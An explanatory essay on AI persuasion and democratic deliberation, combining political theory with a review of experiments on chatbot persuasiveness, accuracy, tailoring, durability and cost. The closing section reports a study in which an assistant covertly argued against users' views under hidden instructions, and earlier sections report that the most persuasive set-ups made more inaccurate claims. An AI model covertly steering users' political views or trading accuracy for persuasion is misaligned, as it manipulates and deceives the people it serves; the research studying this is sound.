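# AI Persuasion and Democratic Deliberation over Contested Policy Goals

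## What does fair deliberation over a policy goal require?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do. Most of it happens through chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce fluent language from vast amounts of text. Parties, candidates and interest groups (organisations that try to move public policy toward their members' or funders' aims) have long relied on speeches, advertisements and doorstep canvassers. A chatbot can canvass a great many people at once at little cost, and in experiments the best ones now change more minds than skilled human advocates do. Rival groups can use the same tool to promote aims that no government could satisfy at the same time.

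How AI persuasion affects democracy is partly an empirical matter, and three questions need separate answers: how persuasive AI is in experiments, how much it changes opinion in ordinary life, and whether it changes what governments decide. The effect also depends on what good public argument would look like, which political theorists were debating long before chatbots existed.

### Two views of democracy

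Deliberation means weighing reasons for and against a choice with others before deciding. Deliberative democrats think this exchange makes a decision legitimate, meaning that even those who lost ought to obey it. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson (2004) set four requirements. Citizens and officials must give one another reasons that people seeking fair terms of cooperation could accept. Those reasons must be public and understandable to the people they are meant for. The discussion must lead to a decision that binds everyone for a time, and that decision must remain open to challenge.

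Their argument is about respect as much as good policy. A law coerces people, so whoever makes it owes them a justification. People who lose out, for example when a health service rations treatment, also have more reason to accept the decision if others weighed their claim on its merits than if they lost because they had less bargaining power.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who did most to revive the idea, set a stricter standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, he held that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in an open process of discussion. That process has two tracks: formal bodies such as legislatures and courts, and the uncoordinated conversation of the wider public. Critics answer that the citizens of a diverse society will never all agree. Gutmann and Thompson expect disagreement to survive most deliberation,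 and they care about how people conduct it rather than requiring universal assent.

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, asks in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2019) what "the will of the people" amounts to once someone has manipulated the public. Most voters know little about most policies and listen mainly to the side they already like, which leaves them open to one-sided persuasion. The ancient Athenians had the same worry after orators helped goad their popular assembly into the disasters of the Peloponnesian War. They changed their procedure so that a decree of the assembly could become law only if a panel of citizens, chosen by lot, heard both sides' arguments for a day and then approved it.

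The rival view is that democracy is mainly a fair competition. In the 1940s the economist Joseph Schumpeter described it as a struggle between leaders for votes, and thought it naive to look for a genuine public will in the result. He argued that parties and interest groups manufacture opinion much as advertisers do, and that voters' real power is to remove a government that has plainly failed. Robert Dahl's early work viewed interest groups more favourably. In his account, farmers want price supports, businesses want low taxes, consumers oppose a sales tax, and policy emerges from bargains among these minorities. On either account, persuasion by organised groups is a normal part of politics, and a persuasive chatbot is another campaign tool.

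In this view's favour, elections give definite results by a procedure that most people accept, and nobody has to judge a voter's reasons. Gutmann and Thompson grant this, but object that a system that takes preferences as given also takes the existing distribution of power as given, including whatever power shaped those preferences. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, sort sceptics' objections to deliberation into three: ordinary people cannot do it, they do not need to because simple cues lead them to roughly the same opinions, and it does harm because confident talkers dominate and like-minded groups drift to extremes.

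In practice the two camps overlap a good deal. Gutmann and Thompson allow bargaining and voting, as long as someone can justify their use in open debate. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, interviewed in 3:16 AM's *The Crisis of Democracy*, treats a minority's long campaign to persuade the public as an ordinary part of democratic debate. The camps disagree about what counts as damage. For a Schumpeterian, an election is sound if the competition was open and the count honest. A deliberative democrat would add that an honest count is worth little if people hold the opinions being counted only because someone tricked them.

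### Facts and goals

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment from the state to everyone. Whether a payment of $1,500 a month would lead people to work less is a factual question. Researchers can pay some people and not others and compare the hours they work. They may argue for years about whether it does, but they broadly agree on what would count as an answer.

A contested policy goal is one that citizens disagree about because they value different things, and not only because they dispute the facts. They may disagree, for example, about how to weigh security against reward for work. Suppose everyone accepted that the payment would cut working hours by five per cent. One citizen might welcome this because some of those hours would go to a sick parent or to looking for a better employer. Another might object that people who work should not have to support people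 who could work and choose not to. Neither has made a factual mistake, and another trial might not bring them any closer.

The two kinds of dispute are connected. If hours turned out not to fall at all, the objector's complaint would matter much less in practice, though its principle would still stand. A persuader can therefore change someone's view of a goal by discussing only facts.

Gutmann and Thompson describe a case where officials mistook one kind of question for the other. In the early 1990s, an Oregon commission ranked several hundred treatments to decide what Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, should cover. It worked mainly from costs and benefits, and placed capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. The public objected to how the commission had weighed the treatments, which better calculations would not have fixed. The commission held community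 meetings and revised the list, and when legislators saw which treatments they would have to cut, they found more money. A majority vote still had to settle the remaining disagreements. The meetings were also flawed, because the poor citizens whom the policy would affect most were largely absent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on democracy describes a promising division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of policy and experts choose the means. This fits the basic income case fairly well, but it does not make the aims any easier to agree on. *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* warns that some conflicts of interest cannot be reconciled with a larger common good without distortion. A fair process can therefore produce winners and losers even when the two sides fully understand each other.

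### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion, in the sense relevant to deliberation, means changing someone's attitude, belief or action by giving reasons or information that they can examine and reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Deception is the clearest case, and it works through a false belief. A campaigner who presents the findings of a basic income trial, with sources, is persuading. A campaigner who says the trial found no fall in work, knowing that it found one, is deceiving. Most of us would also call it manipulation if a campaigner sought out people in the week they lost their jobs and played on their panic, even without saying anything false.

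Philosophers have not managed to draw the line in general. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, notes that the field still lacks a broad theory of manipulation. The main candidates each catch some cases and miss others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) shows:

- *Hidden influence.* People are manipulated when they are unaware of what is moving them. But nagging and guilt trips are perfectly visible.
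- *Trickery.* The manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason. But peer pressure need not trick anybody.
- *Pressure.* Manipulation sits between persuasion and coercion and works by making refusal costly. But a well-placed lie puts no pressure on its target.

Appealing to emotion does not distinguish manipulation from fair persuasion either. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets appeal to fear, and few people object to them. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses the 1964 "Daisy" advertisement, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. Commentators often cite the advertisement as a prime example of manipulation, yet viewers could plainly see that it appealed to fear.

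Selective use of facts is the most awkward case for AI. Suppose three of ten sound studies of basic income support it, and a chatbot accurately cites only those three. Every sentence is true and checkable, but the listener gets a false picture. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, give the selective use of facts as their example of why there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. Noggle reports that the political theorist Nathaniel Klemp proposes a middle category, "strategic persuasion", which is legitimate in politics but less desirable than honest deliberation. Much ordinary advocacy, human or automated, probably belongs in this category.

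It is also hard to say whether a language model can manipulate anyone. On several accounts, a manipulator must know that the reasons they offer are bad, and it is unclear whether a language model knows or intends anything. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by defining deception by its effect, a false belief in the listener, so a chatbot's apparently honest error also counts. Like most AI researchers, they use "persuasion" to cover both rational argument and manipulation. A "persuasive effect" in an experiment therefore measures only how far people's views moved, not whether the means were fair.

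### Four conditions for a fair process

Theorists' lists of what deliberation needs differ in length and wording, but four conditions recur, and they make a usable yardstick.

**Both sides get a hearing.** Fishkin and Luskin say each argument should be met with opposing arguments, and every view with a significant following should get attention. Even a polite debate on basic income fails this standard if it covers the fear that payments will make people idle but leaves out the fear that people will be destitute without them.

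**People can check the claims.** Arguments should rest on reasonably accurate facts. Citizens cannot verify everything themselves, and Gutmann and Thompson do not expect them to. Citizens can reasonably rely on experts who explain the basis of their conclusions in terms citizens can follow, provided there is also some independent ground for trust, such as a good track record or rival experts with a reason to object.

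**No side should win through money, staff or computing power alone**, though budgets need not be equal. Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) gives the example of firms that have little reason to submit to reasoned discussion of labour standards, because they can cheaply move their investment elsewhere if they lose. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock shared this concern, although they wanted less government rather than more discussion. They argued that powerful economic interests organise most easily and then push their costs onto everyone else.

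**People can revise their views.** Participants must be willing to listen, and the decision must stay open to challenge. Gutmann and Thompson argue for this because human understanding is imperfect and because losers accept a decision more readily if they have a chance of reversing it later.

Because a process can meet these conditions to different degrees, Fishkin and Luskin treat deliberation as a continuum. Their own criteria concern only procedure, so participants don't have to accept a particular philosophy.

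### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers typically measure AI persuasion with a randomised experiment. They recruit volunteers and ask how far they agree with a policy, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person either to a conversation in which the AI argues for the policy or to a control conversation, typically with the same AI about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone answers the policy question again. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average except in whether they heard the argument. The control conversation also accounts for any effect of chatting with a machine or answering the same question twice. The persuasive effect is the average final answer in the group that heard the argument minus the average in the control group.

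Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the persuaded group averages 56 and the control group 50, an effect of 6 percentage points on the scale. With 500 people in each group and widely spread answers, the margin of error is a little under 4 points either way, so the true effect is probably between about 2 and 10. In studies that count supporters instead, an effect of 6 percentage points means a net gain of six supporters in every hundred people. The two measures are easy to confuse, but if every opponent moved from 20 to 26 on the scale, their average would rise by 6 points without anyone changing sides.

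To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers are spread. An effect of 6 points is 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 30, but 0.5 if opinions are closer together and the standard deviation is 12. In a follow-up survey weeks or months later, researchers ask both groups the same question again. If the gap has shrunk from 6 points to 3, half the effect has lasted. This holds only if the two groups are still comparable after some people have dropped out.

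How persuasive an AI message appears depends on what it is compared with, as well as on how the effect is calculated. It may do better than no message but no better than one written by a person. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) charted the known trials using the same simple difference in averages for each. They still cautioned against relying on the overall mean, because the trials used different models, formats, issues and points of comparison. Because researchers supply the audience in all such trials, the results measure the effect on people who encounter the argument, but not how many people would encounter it outside a trial.

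A deliberative poll measures how people's opinions change when they hear all sides of an issue. In the procedure Fishkin and Luskin describe, organisers interview a random sample of citizens about an issue and invite them to an event that typically lasts a weekend. Those who accept receive briefing papers that set out the main arguments for and against each proposal, usually after an advisory board of interested parties has checked them for balance and accuracy. At the event, participants discuss the issue in small groups, which the organisers fill at random so that people meet others unlike themselves. Trained moderators encourage quiet participants to speak, keep talkative ones from dominating, and make sure the group discusses every major argument. Each group also prepares questions for panels of experts and policymakers with opposing views. At the end, everyone answers the original questions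 again. Many polls also survey a separate random sample that did not deliberate, to check whether events in the news changed people's opinions. Democracy Journal's *can we deliberate please* quotes Fishkin's 1991 statement that a deliberative poll "models what the public would think" given a better chance to assess the question.

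## How well does AI change people's minds about policy?

In typed conversations with strangers, the best AI systems now change people's views on policy more than champion debaters or professional canvassers do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison, four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, supported the work.

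### AI against skilled humans

Three of the four experiments measured policy views. Participants rated their views before and after discussing a British policy proposal online for about 14 minutes. The website paired them at random with an AI or a human and did not tell them which. The control group gave the same ratings but had a non-political chat.

The researchers recruited 132 ordinary members of the public as persuaders, along with three groups who might do better. For the first group, they ran a knockout tournament in which 1,154 people competed to persuade strangers, and kept 87 of the best. The second group was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The third group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising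 firm, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations each on the job. The top prize for each skilled group was £1,000.

The AI beat all of them. Effects here are in points on the 0–100 scale, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
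| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Before trying again, the coached debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them, reading its instructions, and looking at what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54 per cent. The best estimate is that coaching increased their persuasive effect by one point, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

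No individual human persuader did better than the AI either. The researchers estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, compared with an AI average of 13.9.

Many opponents switched sides, so this average shift does not just reflect opponents becoming a little less opposed. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

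The setting suited the AI in some ways. Everyone had to type, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start a message before the other person had replied. They were also strangers to the people they were persuading, whereas much political persuasion happens between friends or colleagues who trust each other. It is still unknown whether an AI would be more persuasive than a human if the conversation were spoken, or if the human were someone the listener knew.

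### Why the AI wins

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write in the time available. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while an elite debater's averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. This let the AI make about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, counting both true and false ones. Researchers call this kind of measure information density or claim density, though "claim count" is plainer.

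To test the explanation, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to about the length of a debater's and made it wait around 92 seconds before each one. The number of claims it made fell to about 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take about 1.7 points. The slowed AI kept people talking for just as many turns as the fast one, so longer conversations cannot explain the gap. People rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower on how well it understood them.

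Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the fast or slow version, this experiment shows that length and speed together cause much of the AI's advantage. It does not show that the claims themselves cause this advantage, since slowing the AI reduced its words, pace and claims all at once. Long, quick replies might also persuade people by giving them less opportunity to think of objections.

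The evidence that claims in particular drive persuasion is correlational. The first two experiments had 13 groups of persuaders, some human and others different versions of the AI. Differences in average claim count account for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive those groups were, and claim count predicts persuasion better than word count does. After adjusting for claim count, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The pattern is striking, but it rests on 13 averages, and the researchers did not randomly assign how many claims persuaders made, so those who made more may also have been better at other things.

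If claims do persuade people, each one might add a little to the effect. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, and some people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

One result fits the theory poorly. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, who made between four and five, judging by their rise of 54 per cent, or 1.6 claims. Skilled humans therefore seem to persuade more with each claim, or to persuade partly by other means.

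### What makes one model more persuasive than another

In an earlier study by an overlapping team, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults, some of whom took part more than once.

Hackenburg and colleagues first tested whether a conversation with AI persuades people more than a written message. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted readers' views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted people's views by 2.9 points more.

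The study also compared models of different sizes. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, then adjust how it behaves in a stage called post-training. Using ten times as much computing power in the first stage was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasive effect. Post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, so a developer can change how persuasive its model is without making it bigger.

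The researchers also tried post-training models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 past conversations to train a scoring model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the scoring model picked the most promising one. For models that anyone can download and modify, this added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3. It raised one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could do the same. The method added only about 0.6 points to the big companies' models, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations made no detectable difference.

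Instructions mattered as well. The average effect was 8.3 points when researchers told models simply to be as persuasive as they could, and 10.6 when they told models to focus on facts and evidence. Some techniques that political campaigners value did worse than the simple instruction. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on patient, non-judgemental conversation about personal experience.

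All these experiments asked people only how much they agreed with a policy, so the scores cannot show whether someone changed their mind about the facts or about what matters.

### The trade-off with accuracy

In the same project, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. It rated 81 per cent of them as more accurate than not. On a sample of the claims, its ratings were similar to those of professional fact-checkers.

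The most persuasive set-ups produced less accurate claims. With the instruction to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, against 78 per cent with other instructions. Accuracy also fell for GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. It would be 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed, and about 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average set-up.

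The evidence does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the set-ups, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of having to produce a great many facts, since a model may then start to include false ones.

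The trade-off between accuracy and persuasion is not inevitable. Training models on successful past conversations raised the share of accurate claims by almost 5 percentage points without reducing persuasion. In the later contest with human experts, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

That contest did show that listeners are poor at noticing errors. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This undermines one of the basic conditions of fair deliberation, that people can check what they hear. Each claim may be checkable in principle, but at 37 claims in 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds, nobody could look them all up during the conversation.

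### Candidates, ballot measures and advertisements

Voters' opinions of well-known politicians should be harder to change than their views on policies they have barely considered. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025). They randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election.

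In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts among opposing voters were around 10 points. Chatbots also raised sceptics' support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*.

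In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates. In their accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai thought the models were reproducing gaps in their knowledge, "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025). Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which could have made them more guarded or more attentive than ordinary voters.

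Lisa Argyle, a political scientist who has run her own persuasion experiments, reviewed this work and the 19-model project in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025). She judged AI to be "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive".

Comparing chatbots with the advertisements that campaigns already use is one way to judge whether that is a lot. Lin and colleagues made this comparison indirectly, using figures for advertisements from older experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested both in one experiment. It counted the people who supported a policy, so its results are not in the same units as the scale points above.

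In August 2025, researchers showed some Americans a short video that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others discussed the idea with one of four chatbots. The video added about 13 or 14 supporters in every hundred people, and the chatbots added about 20. The researchers also meant to show an advertisement against raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour, but a technical fault left a blank page, so they used a figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two samples. On that comparison, the chatbots won over about 14 people in every hundred and the advertisement about 6.

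The immigration result is therefore the more reliable of the two. Even there, the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbot typically wrote about 600 words per conversation and responded to what people said. The chatbots had more effect per person reached, but people also had to give them much more attention.

That November the researchers tested Grok 4 again alongside three newer models, and had each argue against the participant's existing view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over about 19 in 100 people, OpenAI's GPT-5 about 16, Google's Gemini 3 about 15 and xAI's Grok 4 about 12. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position. This may reflect the participants more than the models, because the people who heard liberal arguments had started with conservative views.

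Chen and colleagues also gave the models the instruction to use facts and evidence that had worked so well in the 19-model project, but this time it brought no overall gain. GPT-5 became much less persuasive: it persuaded 11 people in every hundred with the instruction and 20 without it. Its predecessor, GPT-4.1, had also fallen, from 17 to 13, in the August experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each persuaded about three more people in every hundred with the instruction, but these gains were within the margin of error.

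To find out why, the researchers had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Citing sources and numbers had no measurable link with opinion change. Suggesting a concrete action, such as phoning a state representative, had the strongest link, and GPT-5 did this most when it had no instruction about facts. But the direction of cause is uncertain, because a chatbot may suggest action when the person already seems to be changing their mind.

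These findings cast doubt on the simple rule that more facts mean more persuasion. Lin and colleagues did find that chatbots became much less persuasive when they could not use facts. But Chen and colleagues object that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation generally, which would also reduce its persuasiveness. The evidence suggests that facts usually help an AI persuade, but that pushing it to supply as many as possible makes some models more persuasive and others less.

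### Tailoring arguments to individuals

Tailoring AI messages to each person's background and beliefs, the focus of much public worry about AI persuasion, has so far made them only slightly more persuasive. In the 19-model project, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial view and the reasons behind it. Others also learned from details such as age, gender and party. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

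Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result with Americans in May 2024. They used GPT-4 to argue about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom. One group read a general message, and a second read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their background. A third had a six-turn conversation in which the model made direct arguments, and a fourth had one in which it encouraged them to find their own reasons to reconsider. Most approaches moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the scale. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the general message.

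The two projects had similar results on tailoring but different results on conversation. In the British experiments, conversation was about 40 to 50 per cent more effective than a written message. Argyle and colleagues used an older model and shorter exchanges, and they did not instruct the model to supply as many facts as possible. Any of these could explain why the results on conversation differed.

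Neither project shows that tailoring can never work. Demographic details and a short statement of opinion give a chatbot much less information about a person than a close friend has, or than months of private chats would provide. Even without this information, a conversation is partly tailored because the chatbot responds to what the person writes.

Argyle and colleagues also measured whether people who moved towards their opponents' position came to see those opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect, which deliberative democrats care about too. On immigration they did not, so an AI can evidently narrow a disagreement without improving how the two sides regard each other. On schools they did after a conversation, but many of those conversations had argued for tolerance.

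### From opinions to actions

Interest groups usually want people to act as well as agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, on whether AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

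Talking with the AI for about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Telling the AI to use facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. An AI that could mix several techniques, such as helping people plan when to act or asking first for a small commitment, raised it by 23.7 points.

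The researchers found no correlation between the two kinds of effect. However, they compared only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and eight in the other, and the eight differed little in how many signatures they produced, so a weak relationship would have been hard to detect. A further analysis suggests a plausible reason why the effects might diverge. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. An interest group could therefore use a chatbot to mobilise its sympathisers, and an opinion survey would barely detect the effect.

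The fourth experiment comparing AI with human experts tested whether persuasion also changed what people did. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier campaigns. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI, which concentrated on what a donation would achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence.

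Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are easy, so neither result shows that a chatbot could persuade people to join an organisation, give a large sum or vote differently.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 19-model project, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after they talked to GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

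The contest with human experts had a longer follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants who had discussed policy, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after it, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

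Some of the effect lasted this long, which counts against the sceptical explanation that participants were only telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear. But most of it faded, so its political importance depends on timing. A 13-point shift could matter a great deal in the days before a referendum, while a 2-point shift the following year would easily be lost among everything else that affects opinion. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, and an eight-week field experiment has begun to test this.

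Nearly all these figures also come from studies that paid people to take part. In the 19-model project, participants stayed for seven exchanges on average, though they could have stopped after two for the same money, so some evidently found the discussion interesting. But they had signed up for a study and had little else competing for their attention. David Rand, who worked on both that project and the election experiments, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a chatbot can persuade only people who choose to engage with it.

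## How much AI persuasion reaches people outside experiments?

Very few people outside experiments have the kind of conversation with an AI that has changed minds in experiments. A campaign or interest group has to find an audience, and most of the people it approaches ignore it.

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as a two-step process in which people must receive a message before they can accept it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance. In ordinary life, persuasion also depends on exposure, meaning whether and how often people encounter a persuasive message.

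### What it costs to change one mind

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) combines the two steps into one measure, the amount a campaign must spend to gain one supporter.

Survey experiments on more than 10,000 people compared chatbots with persuasive videos. The chatbots ran on two Anthropic models from 2024 and early 2025 and were about as persuasive as the videos. In the first experiment, support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by about 13 percentage points, whether people used a chatbot or watched a video. About 5 points of that increase remained a month later.

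The team then bought advertisements on Meta's social networks to find people who would talk to a chatbot outside an experiment, first without pay and then for $1. They also worked out the cost of a conversation on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. For comparison, they used the price that campaign professionals reported for an unskippable YouTube advertisement in the 2024 election.

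| Method | Cost of one view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid people from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, people from Meta paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, people from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement would move real viewers only 1 per cent as far as it moved attentive participants in the experiment, the lowest guess among the 12 academics and campaign professionals they surveyed. The median guess, 14 per cent, would cut the advertisement's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter. They applied no discount to the chatbot, even though people who came through Meta seemed less persuadable or less engaged than those on Prolific. They acknowledge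 both choices, but the ranking of the two methods is very uncertain.

It is more certain that the AI accounts for little of the chatbot's cost. Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, and the rest of the money went on finding people to talk to it. A cheaper model would therefore save a campaign almost nothing, while a more persuasive one would lower the cost per vote without bringing more people into conversations.

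Recruiting people on a large scale was also hard. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculated that, at that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Talking to all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 American users would produce about 5,500 votes. A political campaign might do worse, because a university ran these advertisements and people tend to respond better to universities.

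### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

People already talk to an AI company's assistant every day, so the company does not have to recruit an audience. It could try stealth persuasion, covertly adding arguments for a position to conversations about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compares this with overt persuasion, in which the AI argues openly and at length.

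They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For the first four weeks it behaved normally, so that people could get used to it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups:

- The control group kept the normal assistant.
- The stealth group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally, such as in a conversation about the economy.
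- The overt group kept the normal assistant for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week. They chose basic income as the topic to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working, since few Americans have firm views on it and it fits easily into talk about jobs, money or AI itself.

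Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single overt conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, with undecided people counted as opponents, the stealth persuasion would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers also asked about basic income every week and never detected an effect or any sign that one was building up.

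The comparison somewhat favors the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as much in a month as the effects of the conversations in the 19-model project, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain, which is still four times the stealth effect.

Low exposure is part of the explanation. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the topic. Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers had not intervened after five weeks, when only a third of the group had encountered it. They added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page.

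But exposure cannot explain the whole gap. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people whom the arguments actually reached, and it was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most chances to raise the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest chances, yet they were no more persuaded.

The most likely reason is that a passing remark persuades much less than a sustained argument. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical overt one. A separate test supports this, because similar instructions did change opinion when people were discussing the subject itself. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to favour it, and opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations. More than half of that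 shift remained three weeks later.

On five-point scales, the stealth group also rated the assistant a little over a tenth of a point more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did. They were less willing, by a similar amount, to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying this would risk losing customers. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it is based on what people said they would do. The stealth group also trusted and used the assistant about as much as the control group did.

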